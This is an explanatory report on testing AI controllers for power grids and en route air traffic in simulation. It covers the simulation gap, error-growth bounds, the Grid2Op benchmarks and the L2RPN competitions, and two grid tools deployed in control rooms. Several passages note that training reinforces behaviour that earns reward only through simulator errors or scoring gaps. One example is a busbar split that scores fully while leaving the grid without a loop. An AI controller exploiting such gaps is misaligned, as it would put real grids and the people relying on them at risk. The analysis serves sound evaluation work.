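# Testing AI controllers for power grids and air traffic in simulation before deployment

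## What a simulated test of a controller is meant to show

Simulation testing of AI controllers means running a controller on a simulated power grid or airspace before it acts on the real one. A controller (or policy) is a rule that maps the observed state of a system to an action. Developers may learn the rule from data, compute it by optimisation or write it by hand, and the tests are much the same in each case. A simulator is software that computes how the grid or the traffic would respond to the action. A digital twin is a simulator that engineers build from one real system's data and keep updating with data from that system.

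Both industries used simulators before they used AI. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic course at NATS, the main provider of air traffic services in the UK, where trainees work through about thirty simulator exercises. Grid control rooms have long used software that calculates the effect of a proposed change. A newer use of simulators is to train and judge software that chooses the actions itself.

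### Why trial and error has to happen elsewhere

Many of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of it. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) puts the experience this requires at many thousands of simulated hours. On a live system, the early, bad attempts would black out cities or put aircraft on collision courses. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) therefore rules out any interaction with the physical network during training.

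Even a finished controller that rarely errs is hard to judge on the live system. Dangerous situations are infrequent, and testers can't make lightning strike a chosen power line. Traffic never repeats exactly, so two controllers never face the same conditions. In a simulator, developers can give both controllers the same conditions as often as they like. Simulators can also run faster than real time. The digital twin of London's en route airspace that Pepper and colleagues built runs a single sector at about 50 times real time, so it can simulate 10,000 hours of traffic in a little over eight days.

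### What a grid operator does

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to substations, where transformers lower the voltage for local distribution. Power spreads over all available lines according to their electrical properties, so the operator cannot send it from a chosen generator to a chosen town. Operators use a power flow calculation to find the voltages and line loadings that result from generation, demand and the layout of the network. The full alternating current (AC) equations are nonlinear. Engineers also use a linear simplification called DC power flow, which is easier to solve but leaves out voltage limits.

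Kelly and colleagues describe three constraints that a power grid must meet at all times. First, every line has a thermal limit, because current heats the metal and makes the line sag, and in a bad case the electricity jumps to the ground. Second, voltage must stay within roughly 90 to 110 per cent of its nominal value, or it can collapse and bring down the system. Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that swings back and forth without delivering net energy. Third, generation must match demand from moment to moment. Frequency (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America) measures that balance, and a deviation of about 2 hertz will probably bring down the whole grid.

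The grid must also stay within these limits after losing any single component, a requirement called N-1 security. When a line drops out, its power moves to the remaining lines, which may overload and drop out in turn. Operators therefore spend much of their effort preparing for possible failures.

The cheapest remedies are topology actions, which redirect power without changing generation. An operator can switch a line in or out, or rearrange the connections to the busbars, the conductors inside a substation that join lines, generators and loads. Moving some connections to a separate busbar splits the substation electrically in two. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) call the cost of such actions negligible compared with redispatch, in which the operator pays generators to change their output. Disconnecting customers is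 the last resort.

There are far more topology actions than control-room software can check in the time available, and according to Kelly and colleagues, operators usually rely on experience instead. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) points out that each action also affects the later state of the grid and which actions remain open to the operator. Researchers are interested in reinforcement learning for topology control because it was designed for problems with very many options and delayed consequences.

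### What an en route air traffic controller does

En route control deals with aircraft between airports, mostly at high altitude. The airspace consists of three-dimensional blocks called sectors. London's area control centre combines its 32 sectors into 5 to 15 groups, depending on traffic. One tactical air traffic controller normally manages each group, often with support from a planning colleague.

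A tactical air traffic controller issues clearances, which are binding instructions to pilots to fly a heading, climb to a level, change speed or go direct to a waypoint. The controller's first duty is to keep aircraft separated, which in UK en route airspace means at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Aircraft must also leave the sector at the point and level agreed with the neighbouring sector. This agreement is called a coordination.

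Carvell and colleagues stress that safe air traffic control requires much more than keeping aircraft the minimum distance apart. NATS teaches trainees to leave traffic arranged so that aircraft would stay separated even if the controller gave no further instructions. This resembles N-1 security in power grids. In both jobs, a situation can be unacceptable without breaking any limit, so a test that only counts broken limits will not detect it.

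The work also involves a lot of guessing, because the air traffic controller does not know an aircraft's mass, the exact wind around it or how quickly the pilot will respond, and each of these affects where the aircraft will be in five minutes.

### The test loop

A simulated test repeats one cycle. The controller receives an observation, usually only part of the simulator's current state, and returns an action. The simulator then computes the next state, and a scoring rule assigns a number to the result. The table describes this cycle for two test environments: Grid2Op, an open-source package from the French transmission operator RTE, and the London twin of Pepper and colleagues.

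| | Power grid (Grid2Op) | En route airspace (London twin) |
|---|---|---|
| State | Line and busbar connections, generation, demand | Positions, levels and speeds, clearances in force, true wind |
| Observation | The present grid, without future demand | Aircraft positions, flight plans, forecast wind |
| Action | Switch a line, rearrange busbars, redispatch | Change heading, level, speed or route |
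| Simulated response | A power flow solver recalculates the grid; lines overloaded for too long disconnect | A simple pilot model delays the instruction; a trajectory predictor moves the aircraft |
| Score | How long the grid survives, and at what cost | Losses of separation, fuel use, compliance with coordinations |

A step in Grid2Op usually represents five minutes, while the radar picture in the London twin refreshes about every six seconds. Agents in the twin can look up a wind forecast but, by design, can't see the actual wind that moves the aircraft, just as a human controller can't.

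In reinforcement learning, the standard score is the expectation of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call this expectation the value of the policy.

### Three questions behind one score

Suppose a controller keeps a simulated grid running through every test scenario. That result answers one question, whether the controller is good in the simulator. It leaves open whether the simulator matches reality, and whether the test scenarios cover what will occur. The simulation gap, the difference between a controller's performance in the simulator and its performance in the real system, splits along the same lines:

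real score − simulated score = (effect of simulator errors, on the scenarios that really occur) + (effect, inside the simulator, of having tested on a different mix of scenarios)

The two terms can cancel, as when a pessimistic simulator offsets an easy set of scenarios. A good match between simulated and real scores over a quiet month therefore proves little about either term. The terms also call for different evidence. To check the match with reality, engineers use model validation, in which they compare the simulator's output with records of real events and judge whether it is good enough for a stated use. To check coverage, they need to know what happens on the real system and how often, including events so rare that ordinary sampling would miss them. Accounting for such rare events is the main problem in testing collision avoidance systems.

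Coverage has to start from a stated range of conditions, called the operational design domain. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) exclude emergency, military and police flights from the data behind the London twin, and its machine-learned trajectory model was trained on flights from July to September 2019. A controller's success in that twin is therefore weak evidence that it could handle an emergency descent in January. Keane and colleagues propose checking live data against the stated domain so that the twin can warn an agent when its predictions are no longer trustworthy.

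The questions are hard to separate in practice because the controller's actions partly determine which states it encounters. A new grid controller may favour busbar arrangements that human operators have seldom used, so there are few records to check the simulator against. Training makes this worse because it reinforces any behaviour that earns reward in the simulator, even if the reward exists only because of a simulator error.

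The score may also measure the wrong thing. Carvell and colleagues doubt that numerical metrics can capture good air traffic control at all, and have human instructors grade the agents.

### Accuracy and fidelity

How well a simulator matches reality depends on its accuracy and its fidelity. Accuracy is how closely simulated quantities match measured ones, by a stated metric. Fidelity is how completely and realistically the simulator represents the parts of the real system that matter for its intended use. Keane and colleagues break fidelity down into whether all the relevant components are present, whether each is detailed enough, and whether the behaviour is physically plausible.

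A grid model can approximate some quantities well and still leave out the failures a test needs to detect. DC power flow is an example. Kelly and colleagues consider it a good approximation for problems about line loadings, but it neglects reactive power and voltage limits. A controller tested on it could therefore lose no points for actions that would push a real grid towards voltage collapse. Computing the line loadings more precisely would not fix this.

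Missing variation does the same damage and is harder to spot. In an invented example, half of all aircraft of some type descend at 1,800 feet per minute and half at 2,200, while the simulator gives every one of them the average, 2,000. Its error of 200 feet per minute is small compared with the mean absolute error of 566 feet per minute that Pepper and colleagues measured for their own model's average-based predictions of real Boeing 737-800 descents. The industry-standard model did considerably worse. Suppose one such aircraft descends towards another that is flying level 7,100 feet below its starting height, and the two remain within 5 nautical miles of each other until three minutes into the descent. In the simulator, their vertical distance never falls below 1,100 feet during that time, so separation holds on every run, but in reality the faster half of the aircraft come within 500 feet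 vertically.

The London twin deals with this by drawing each simulated aircraft's performance at random from distributions fitted to past flights. Pepper and colleagues give a second reason for this randomness, which is that many learning methods will memorise noise-free trajectories if given them, and then do poorly on real traffic.

### How small errors grow

Small errors in a simulator's prediction of the next step can grow into large errors over a day, since each step starts from the errors of the last. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for a different purpose, to study how efficiently a program can explore an unknown environment.

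The lemma compares one policy in two systems, the real one and the simulated one, with the same rewards, all between 0 and 1. It assumes that for every state and action the two systems' probabilities for the next state differ by at most ε in total variation. This means that no event has a probability in the simulator more than ε away from its real probability. Then the value V in the real system and the value V̂ in the simulator satisfy

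|V − V̂| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)².

The proof starts from the fact that the value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Subtracting the simulated value from the real one cancels the rewards and leaves two parts. The first comes from the difference in probabilities and is at most γε/(1 − γ), because no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). The second comes from the difference in the next state's value and is at most γ times the largest such difference over all states. If Δ is that largest difference, then Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the bound.

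With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, so one part in a thousand per step becomes almost a tenth of the scale. With γ = 0.999 and the same ε, the bound is 999 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, which excludes almost nothing.

Part of this growth comes from the method of proof. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual argument counts a new share of probability as misplaced at every step, until the total exceeds 1. The paper's corrected bound is about 9.0 in the first case and about 500 in the second. Lobel and Parr construct a pair of systems that reaches this bound exactly, so it can't be improved without further assumptions. For a grid, the pair would be a simulator in which the lights always stay on and a real network with a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of a permanent blackout.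 In the first case, the simulated value is 100 and the real value is about 91.

By their argument, the guarantee also weakens as a test gets longer. After t steps, the simulated and real distributions over states share at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of their probability. For ε = 0.001 and five-minute steps, this lower bound is about 90 per cent after eight hours and 13 per cent after a week.

Bounds of this kind are rarely enough to decide a real case, mainly because nobody knows ε. It is the worst-case error over all states and actions, but records cover only the states that past operators reached and the actions they took there. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead averages the error over the states the policy visits in the simulator. This is less demanding, but someone still has to know the error in those states. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022)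 gives a version based on the error on recorded data. It adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the records, so the records guarantee less when a controller acts very differently from past operators.

Total variation is also an awkward measure for physical quantities. If a deterministic simulator puts a line at 80.1 per cent of its limit and the true figure is 80.0, the two predicted distributions do not overlap, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead measures how far apart the predictions are. If each step adds an error of at most D and the dynamics multiply any existing difference by at most K, the error after n steps is at most D(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹). After 50 steps that is about 10D for K = 0.9, 50D for K = 1 and more than 1,100D for K = 1.1. A mediocre simulator may therefore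 be adequate for a system that damps disturbances, but a more accurate one is needed for a system close to instability, which is where a grid controller is most needed.

Even if ε were known, the lemma would concern average reward and would not show whether the scenarios were the right ones. It is best taken as a reason not to infer long-run reliability from good one-step predictions.

### The usual order of tests

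No calculation closes the simulation gap, so developers narrow it in stages, each time replacing more of the simulation with parts of the real system. Not every project goes through all the stages.

1. Offline simulation. The controller runs against the simulator alone, usually faster than real time and over a large number of scenarios.
2. Hardware-in-the-loop or human-in-the-loop simulation. Real control equipment exchanges signals with a simulator running in real time, or qualified staff watch the controller work, question its choices and take over when they want to.
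3. Shadow mode. The controller runs on live data while its developers record its outputs and nobody acts on them, so the real system never responds to its choices. Keane and colleagues plan such a trial for one sector of UK airspace.
4. Advisory use. The system makes recommendations in live operation and a human decides whether to carry them out. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020) trains an agent for this role, proposing topology actions to a grid operator.
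5. Closed-loop operation. The controller's actions take effect without prior human approval. Carvell and colleagues, writing in early 2026, knew of no system in operation that automates an air traffic controller's decisions.

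## Grid2Op and the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

RTE developed Grid2Op for the offline stage of testing. Its main use has been in the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which RTE launched in 2019 to encourage research on reinforcement learning for grid control. Competitors write a controller that has to keep a simulated transmission grid running, mostly with topology actions. The developers' tutorial, Grid2Op (2020), describes this as a small part of what grid operators do in real time.

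### One step of the simulator

Grid2Op keeps three parts separate: the generation and demand time series, the power flow solver, and the controller, which its users call an agent. An episode usually lasts between a week and a month. At five minutes per step, a four-week episode has 8,064 steps.

In Grid2Op, the agent observes each line's loading ρ, which is the ratio of the line's flow to its thermal limit. It also observes how many steps each line has been overloaded, whether each line is connected, and which busbar each generator, load and line end connects to.

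Besides topology actions and redispatch, the agent can curtail wind and solar plants (order them to produce less) and charge or discharge storage units on grids that have them. By default, it may change only one substation and one line per step. A cooldown period must pass before it can change the same substation or line again. Ramp limits restrict how much a generator's output can change from one step to the next.

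Most of the choices concern which busbar each element connects to. A substation with two busbars and n connected elements has 2ⁿ⁻¹ distinct arrangements, because swapping the two busbars changes nothing. Seven elements give 64 arrangements and seventeen give 65,536. Some are useless, such as those that leave a load on a busbar with no line.

Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2GRID-TR*, give the order of events within a step:

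1. Random events occur, such as a fault that disconnects a line.
2. The agent's action takes effect.
3. The simulator updates the cooldown counters and takes lines out for planned maintenance.
4. The solver calculates the new power flow. If the grid has failed, the episode ends. Otherwise the simulator disconnects any line that has been overloaded for too long.
5. The agent receives the next observation.

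The solver, or backend, is exchangeable. Grid2Op comes with an open-source solver called PandaPower, and users can choose between AC and DC power flow.

The agent gets advance notice of planned maintenance but not of unplanned outages. Many test environments create these outages with an opponent, a program that disconnects lines to imitate storms, falling trees or cyberattacks.

By default, Grid2Op disconnects a line after two steps above its thermal limit and keeps it out of service for ten steps, or 50 minutes. It also disconnects a line immediately if the flow reaches a second threshold, for example twice the thermal limit. Benchmarks change these settings, which is one reason to be careful when comparing their scores. For example, MARL2Grid-TR disconnects lines only after more than three steps of overload.

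The episode ends in a blackout as soon as any load or generator loses its connection, the grid breaks into separate parts, or the power flow equations have no solution. Losing one load therefore counts the same as losing the whole grid. Real operators can disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest, but an agent can't under these rules.

### An overload and a busbar split

A small invented grid shows how a busbar split can relieve an overloaded line. Substation A has two generators producing 120 megawatts (MW) each, and substation C has a load of 240 MW. One line runs directly from A to C, and two more connect them through substation B. All three lines have the same electrical properties, and each has a limit of 150 MW. The calculation uses DC power flow and ignores losses.

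Power divides between the two routes in inverse proportion to their impedance, or opposition to current. The route through B consists of two lines, so it has twice the impedance of the direct line and carries half as much power. The direct line carries 160 MW and the route through B carries 80 MW. The direct line is overloaded, with ρ = 160/150 = 1.07.

If the agent does nothing, the simulator disconnects the direct line after two steps. The lines through B then carry all 240 MW, 160 per cent of their limit, and trip after another two steps. C loses its supply and the episode ends about 20 minutes after the overload began.

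Now suppose the agent splits substation A. It leaves one generator and the direct line on the first busbar, and moves the other generator and the line to B onto the second. Each generator can then send out its 120 MW over only one line.

| Line | Limit (MW) | Flow before the split | Flow after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 150 | 160 (ρ = 1.07) | 120 (ρ = 0.80) |
| A to B | 150 | 80 (ρ = 0.53) | 120 (ρ = 0.80) |
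| B to C | 150 | 80 (ρ = 0.53) | 120 (ρ = 0.80) |

The split removes the overload without changing any generator's output, but it also leaves the grid without a loop, so losing any line would cut off a generator and end the episode immediately. Before the split, losing a line would have overloaded the remaining route, but the agent would have had two more steps to respond. If no line fails, an agent that makes this split receives the full score for survival.

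### The agent's look-ahead

Grid2Op provides a look-ahead function that lets an agent try out an action before committing to it. The function estimates the state of the grid at the next step. Agents usually use one number from this estimate, the highest loading on any line. In the example, if demand stayed the same, that number would be 1.07 for doing nothing and 0.80 for the split. The estimate would not show what happens if a line fails half an hour later.

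The simplest agent that uses this function is the greedy agent. It waits until a line's loading passes a threshold such as 95 per cent, simulates every action on its list, and takes the one with the lowest predicted maximum loading. It involves no learning, yet it has proved hard to beat.

### The competitions from 2019 to 2023

The first competition used an older simulator, PyPowNet, and the later ones used Grid2Op. The table is based on the history in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues.

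| Competition | Substations | What the organisers added | Winning controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Topology actions only | Two winners: a learned policy without look-ahead, and a learned policy whose best suggestions the look-ahead checked |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance; about 65,000 possible actions | A learned policy for busbars, with a fixed rule that reconnects lines |
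| Summer 2020 | 36 and 118 | Redispatch; an opponent on the smaller grid; 30 per cent renewables on the larger | One team won both parts with a neural network that shortlists actions and a look-ahead that picks one |
| 2021 | 36 | Alarms to a human operator | Expert rules, what appears to be the 2020 winner's network, and emergency redispatch |
| 2022 | 118 | Storage; 40 per cent renewables | Tree search guided by a neural network, with an optimiser for redispatch |
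| 2023 | 118 | Repeat of 2022 | A learned agent for topology, with an optimiser for redispatch |

In 2020 the organisers introduced a score that runs from −100 to 100. An immediate blackout scores −100, and an agent that never acts scores 0 by definition. An agent that finishes a scenario safely gets 80, and the remaining 20 points depend on how much it reduces energy losses.

In 2021 the agents also had to call for help. They earned points if they raised an alarm in good time before a blackout, and more if they named the right one of three areas. A limited budget of alarms kept them from raising one at every step. A newer environment in Grid2Op, from 2023, asks for alerts about particular lines instead. By not raising an alert, the agent claims that it could keep the grid running for the next hour even if the opponent disconnected that line. The simulator checks the claim only when the opponent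 does attack the line:

| | Grid survives the hour | Blackout within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent raised an alert | −1 | +2 |
| Agent raised no alert | +1 | −10 |

If the agent estimates the probability of a blackout as p, an alert earns an average reward of 2p − (1 − p) and silence earns (1 − p) − 10p. These are equal at p = 1/7, so to maximise this part of the reward, the agent should warn the operator when it thinks a blackout is more than about 14 per cent likely.

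Most of the successful entries combined learning with search and hand-written rules. Under one common rule, the controller does nothing until the load on a line passes a threshold, on average 93 per cent of the line's limit. Under other rules, it reconnects lines as soon as possible, or returns every substation to its normal arrangement when the grid is lightly loaded. Competitors also cut the list of possible actions drastically before training. The team that came second on the smaller grid in summer 2020 kept 208 actions, which it found by running a greedy agent and recording the actions the agent took.

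Entries with little or no learning did well too. An expert system that simulated 200 topology actions came second on the 118-substation grid in 2020. In 2021 the second-placed team controlled the grid with a greedy search over 208 actions and used a neural network only for its alarms. In 2022 the runners-up used brute-force search and an optimiser. They had also tried reinforcement learning but got no better results. The third-placed agent that year chose from 1,000 randomly selected line-switching actions combined with redispatch.

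Learned policies usually won, but search methods came close behind. It is hard to tell how much the learning contributed because the entries differed in so many other ways. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) also note in *RL2Grid* that each competition used its own time series, which makes results hard to compare between years.

### Results on the standard benchmarks

RL2Grid is an attempt to make such comparisons possible. It has 39 tasks on seven versions of the 14-, 36- and 118-substation grids. Thirty-two of the tasks are topology tasks, with action lists that range from 50 entries to more than 73,000. The other seven use redispatch and curtailment. An agent's score is its survival rate, the share of a simulated month for which it keeps the grid running.

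Marchesini and colleagues trained several standard algorithms on these tasks. On the 14-substation grid with 50 actions, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, reached a survival rate of 74 per cent. Adding a rule that the controller does nothing while every line is below 95 per cent of its limit raised this to 99 per cent. The same rule raised the survival rate of DQN, an older algorithm, from 7 to 86 per cent.

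On larger grids, no combination came close to lasting the month. PPO with a rule that restores the original topology when the grid is safe did best in the main comparison, surviving 29 per cent of the month on 36 substations and 28 per cent on 118, or about eight days. The researchers measured survival at the end of training, which they stopped after 48 hours of computing, so longer training might improve these results.

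Marchesini and colleagues also penalised one version of PPO during training for overloading lines. That version overloaded them more severely than the one without the penalty. They suspect the extra constraint made the whole task too hard to learn.

MARL2Grid-TR divides the grid into zones and gives each zone its own agent, since several operators often share a real grid. Marchesini and colleagues tested their trained agents on two years of data. On the 14-substation grid, an agent that did nothing survived 18 per cent of the time, and four of the seven learned controllers did worse. A multi-agent version of PPO survived 79 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for a single PPO agent.

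The multi-agent version of PPO failed at topology control on 118 substations. Marchesini and colleagues give several reasons, including that relieving lines in one zone often overloads lines far away. Redispatch was easier on that grid, and PPO survived 67 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for doing nothing and 34 per cent for a simple rule that reconnects lines. Another learned agent with that rule built in survived only 25 per cent of the time, so the learned part made it perform worse than the rule alone.

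The rule of leaving a safe grid alone helped a lot in RL2Grid, but here, with several agents on the 14-substation grid, it cut survival during training from about 84 per cent to about 20 per cent. The researchers attribute the drop to the agents having too few chances to practise coordinated changes.

These figures don't compare learned agents with greedy ones. Van der Sar and colleagues did so on a 14-substation grid, using a list of 133 topology actions and five PPO training runs. Without unplanned outages, the greedy agent completed every episode, while PPO completed 78.6 per cent of them and survived 87.3 per cent of all time steps.

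Van der Sar and colleagues then improved PPO by changing its settings. Raising the activation threshold from 95 to 99 per cent alone increased the share of completed episodes from 78.6 to 92.6 per cent. The best combination of settings reached 97.8 per cent, still below the greedy agent. The table lists these results alongside those of MARL2Grid-TR.

| Test | Doing nothing | Best simple rule tested | Best learned agent tested |
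|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Sar and colleagues: 14 substations, topology, no outages | 20.9% | 100% (greedy) | 98.7% |
| Van der Sar and colleagues: the same grid with an opponent | 1.9% | 9.9% (greedy) | 8.6% |
| MARL2Grid-TR: 14 substations, topology | 18% | none reported | 79% |
| MARL2Grid-TR: 118 substations, redispatch | 29% | 34% (reconnect lines) | 67% |

*Share of time steps survived.*

Learned agents look impressive compared with an agent that does nothing, but less so compared with a greedy search. The 79 per cent in MARL2Grid-TR might not be a good result, given that a greedy agent scored 100 on a similar grid. However, the two tests had different settings, and only the MARL2Grid-TR test included maintenance.

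The greedy agent may be fast enough even for a large grid, although speed is the usual argument for learning. In the survey's test, it needed about 370 milliseconds per decision, or roughly 2.8 milliseconds for each action on its list, while PPO needed about 2 milliseconds per decision. At that rate, the greedy agent could check all of the nearly 67,000 actions on RL2Grid's 36-substation grid in about three minutes, which fits into a five-minute step. Power flows on the larger grid would take longer to solve, but the agent could check many actions in parallel.

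Speed is a much stronger reason to use a learned policy when actions must also meet N-1 security. Checking every action against the loss of each of that grid's 59 lines would take about three hours at the same rate. A learned policy that shortlists a few dozen actions would be very useful, even if a conventional calculation made the final choice.

### Omissions that could change the ranking

Grid2Op's rules do not require N-1 security. An opponent tests for it only partly, by disconnecting some lines at some moments. Marchesini and colleagues would prefer environments that check every possible failure, or opponents designed to find the weaknesses of the particular agent being tested.

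Outages can change which agent looks best. Van der Sar and colleagues found this when they tested the same agents on the same grid with and without an opponent that causes outages. The table shows their results for four versions of PPO.

| Version of PPO | Steps survived, no outages | Steps survived, with outages |
|---|---|---|
| Observes only line loadings | 96.0% | 4.2% |
| Baseline | 87.3% | 4.7% |
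| Baseline trained with outages | 57.9% | 5.7% |
| Only nine actions, chosen by experts | 56.2% | 5.4% |

The two versions that perform best without outages perform worst when lines fail. A developer who chose an agent by its score without outages would therefore pick the one least able to cope with a line failure. But the differences in the right-hand column are small, and no agent completed an episode. The opponent's attacks may also be unreasonably severe, because other researchers found that losing certain lines makes this grid almost impossible to operate. Van der Sar and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a more balanced opponent.

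For the other omissions, the effect on the ranking is a matter of judgement.

Grid2Op gives agents the exact state of the grid, and their look-ahead uses the same software that then computes the outcome. A real control room has to estimate the state from imperfect measurements and plan with an imperfect model. These errors would probably affect greedy agents and tree search most, because they choose between actions based on small differences in predicted loading. A policy that acts without look-ahead would receive the same faulty measurements but would not rely on faulty predictions.

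The benchmarks use synthetic time series of demand and generation, produced by a program called ChroniX2Grid. Training and test scenarios therefore share any patterns that the program gets wrong. This probably favours learned agents, which may have adapted to those patterns, over a greedy agent, which is not trained.

Grid2Op normally gives each substation two busbars and lets any element connect to either. In real substations, many of these connections are impossible. An agent that relies on a few powerful ways of splitting substations between busbars could lose most of its ability if the real equipment doesn't allow them. Recent versions let users change the number of busbars, but in May 2025 van der Sar and colleagues knew of no study that had done so.

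Engineers disagree about how often operators can switch a component without damaging it, and the benchmarks barely penalise switching. In the survey's test without outages, the greedy agent used 65 different substation arrangements, while the PPO agent with the improved settings used about 7. If the PPO agent also switched less often, a realistic penalty for each switch would improve its results relative to the greedy agent's. Stricter limits on overloads might do the same, since real operators do everything they can to prevent overloads, whereas Grid2Op allows short ones. One of the improved PPO agents had an overloaded line 0.003 per cent of the time, compared with 0.014 per cent for the greedy agent.

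Grid2Op itself handles voltage control and the balance between generation and demand, so an agent's score is a poor measure of how well it would manage either. The solver calculates only the steady state the grid reaches after each change. According to Marchesini and colleagues, this leaves out fast transients and the detailed behaviour of protection equipment and of inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. Grid2Op uses simple timers to model the protection that disconnects overloaded lines. A switching action that looks harmless in the steady state could cause problems within seconds on a real grid, and agents that switch often would run that risk more often.

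Grid2Op's developers designed it for decisions that a human could make today, roughly once a minute, not to simulate the much faster controls that are often already automatic. They say users can train an agent with a fast, approximate solver and then switch to an accurate one, with data from real past grid states, with almost no effort. If the new solver simulates the grid continuously through time, it can also replace Grid2Op's timers.

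This is a fair answer to the complaint that Grid2Op doesn't model automatic control, but a weaker one to the question of whether an agent's slow decisions leave the grid in a condition that the automatic controls can handle. Answering that question requires connecting a more detailed backend and scoring the agents again. A new solver also wouldn't change the list of outages, the substation layouts or the scoring rule, and the measured reversal came from changing the outages alone.

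The benchmark grids are also small. The largest has 118 substations, while the models that transmission operators use can have thousands of nodes. The developers describe Grid2Op as a research testbed and say it has not been tested in production. Marchesini and colleagues expect any agent trained on it to go through more offline simulation and a period in shadow mode, with filters that block unsafe actions, before operators adopt the agent widely.

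## Grid Mind and GridOptions: two tools taken from simulation into grid control rooms

Agents trained in Grid2Op mostly control synthetic grids, but two other tools run in transmission control rooms on the operators' own data. Grid Mind is a reinforcement learning agent for voltage control. GEIRI North America, a research institute in California, developed it with funding from the Chinese grid company State Grid. State Grid's control centre in Jiangsu province installed it in November 2019. GridOptions proposes topology actions to operators at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator. It finds these actions through search and optimisation rather than learning.

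An AC power flow calculation checks what each tool proposes. Nearly all the published figures come from the developers, and they are predictions from such calculations, not meter readings taken on the grid afterwards.

### Grid Mind on a test grid

A power plant holds the voltage at its terminals near a set point by producing or absorbing reactive power. Operators can change these set points to keep voltages across the grid within limits. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) write in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that engineers usually work out such manual actions in advance for the worst cases they expect, so the actions can be too cautious or too risky for the actual conditions.

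The first version of Grid Mind controlled a standard test grid with 14 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet) and five generators. Each generator had five possible voltage set points between 0.95 and 1.05 times the nominal value, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. In each training case, a solver calculated the power flow for a random operating condition. If the voltage at any bus was outside the same range, the agent chose a combination and the solver recalculated the voltages. They repeated this until every voltage was within limits, the equations had no solution or the agent ran out of attempts.

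Diao and colleagues trained the agent on 10,000 conditions, with each load between 80 and 120 per cent of its normal value. It learned to fix most cases with one or two actions, even when a line was out of service.

Thayer and Overbye (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, reproduced the experiment and found that the task was easier than it looked. Three of the five generators start with set points above the upper limit, so every case without an outage begins with some voltages too high and none too low. Their version of the agent solved all 5,000 of these test cases using only two of the 3,125 set-point combinations. When they added line outages, it solved 83.8 per cent of cases. If its first action failed, it sometimes repeated that action, or cycled through the same few, until the episode ended.

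Thayer and Overbye then made the task harder by varying the loads more widely, choosing at random which generators were running and removing one line in every case. They compared their learned agents with a simple rule that adjusts the generator electrically closest to the worst voltage. Of the cases that began with a voltage outside the limits, the best learned agent solved 36.2 per cent, the rule 40.8 per cent and random actions 16.5 per cent. The researchers suspect that few of the remaining cases had any solution. No learned agent beat the rule on grids with 200 and 500 buses either.

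### The agent in Jiangsu

The installed version covers the high-voltage grid of one city, Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators in five power plants. According to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020), it receives a snapshot of the grid every five minutes from the control centre's energy management system, the software operators use to monitor and control the network.

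The agent observes the voltage and phase angle at each bus and the active and reactive power on each line. It then chooses a voltage set point for each plant, anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 times nominal. Because these values are continuous, the developers replaced the original algorithm with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its choices. The agent should keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 times nominal, keep lines within their ratings, and cut transmission losses by at least 0.5 per cent.

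The reward depends on the power flow that results from the action. The table treats a change in losses as a share of the original losses, as the formula's 2 per cent threshold implies.

| Result of the power flow calculation | Reward |
|---|---|
| A voltage or line limit is still broken | Negative, and lower for larger violations |
| Limits met, losses lower | 50, plus 10 for each percentage point saved |
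| Limits met, losses up by less than 2 per cent | −1, minus 0.5 for each percentage point added |
| Limits met, losses up by 2 per cent or more | −100 |

Each snapshot is a separate episode. The agent proposes set points, and the control centre's own AC power flow program calculates the result. If the result isn't good enough, the agent tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts. The developers ran three training processes in parallel and updated them twice a week so the agent could follow changes in the grid.

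Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, Diao and colleagues collected 7,249 snapshots. They report that the agent provided valid controls for 99.41 per cent of them and reduced losses by 3.64 per cent on average. It fully resolved the voltage violations in 1,014 of the 1,019 snapshots that had them and improved the other five. It needed less than 20 milliseconds per decision.

Several details weaken these figures. Six out of seven snapshots had no voltage violation, so the 99.41 per cent mostly describes a healthy grid. One snapshot every five minutes would have produced about 12,100 over those 42 days, but 40 per cent are missing, and Diao and colleagues don't explain why. They trained on snapshots for which the power flow had a solution. If they selected the whole set that way, the missing snapshots may include some of the most stressed states.

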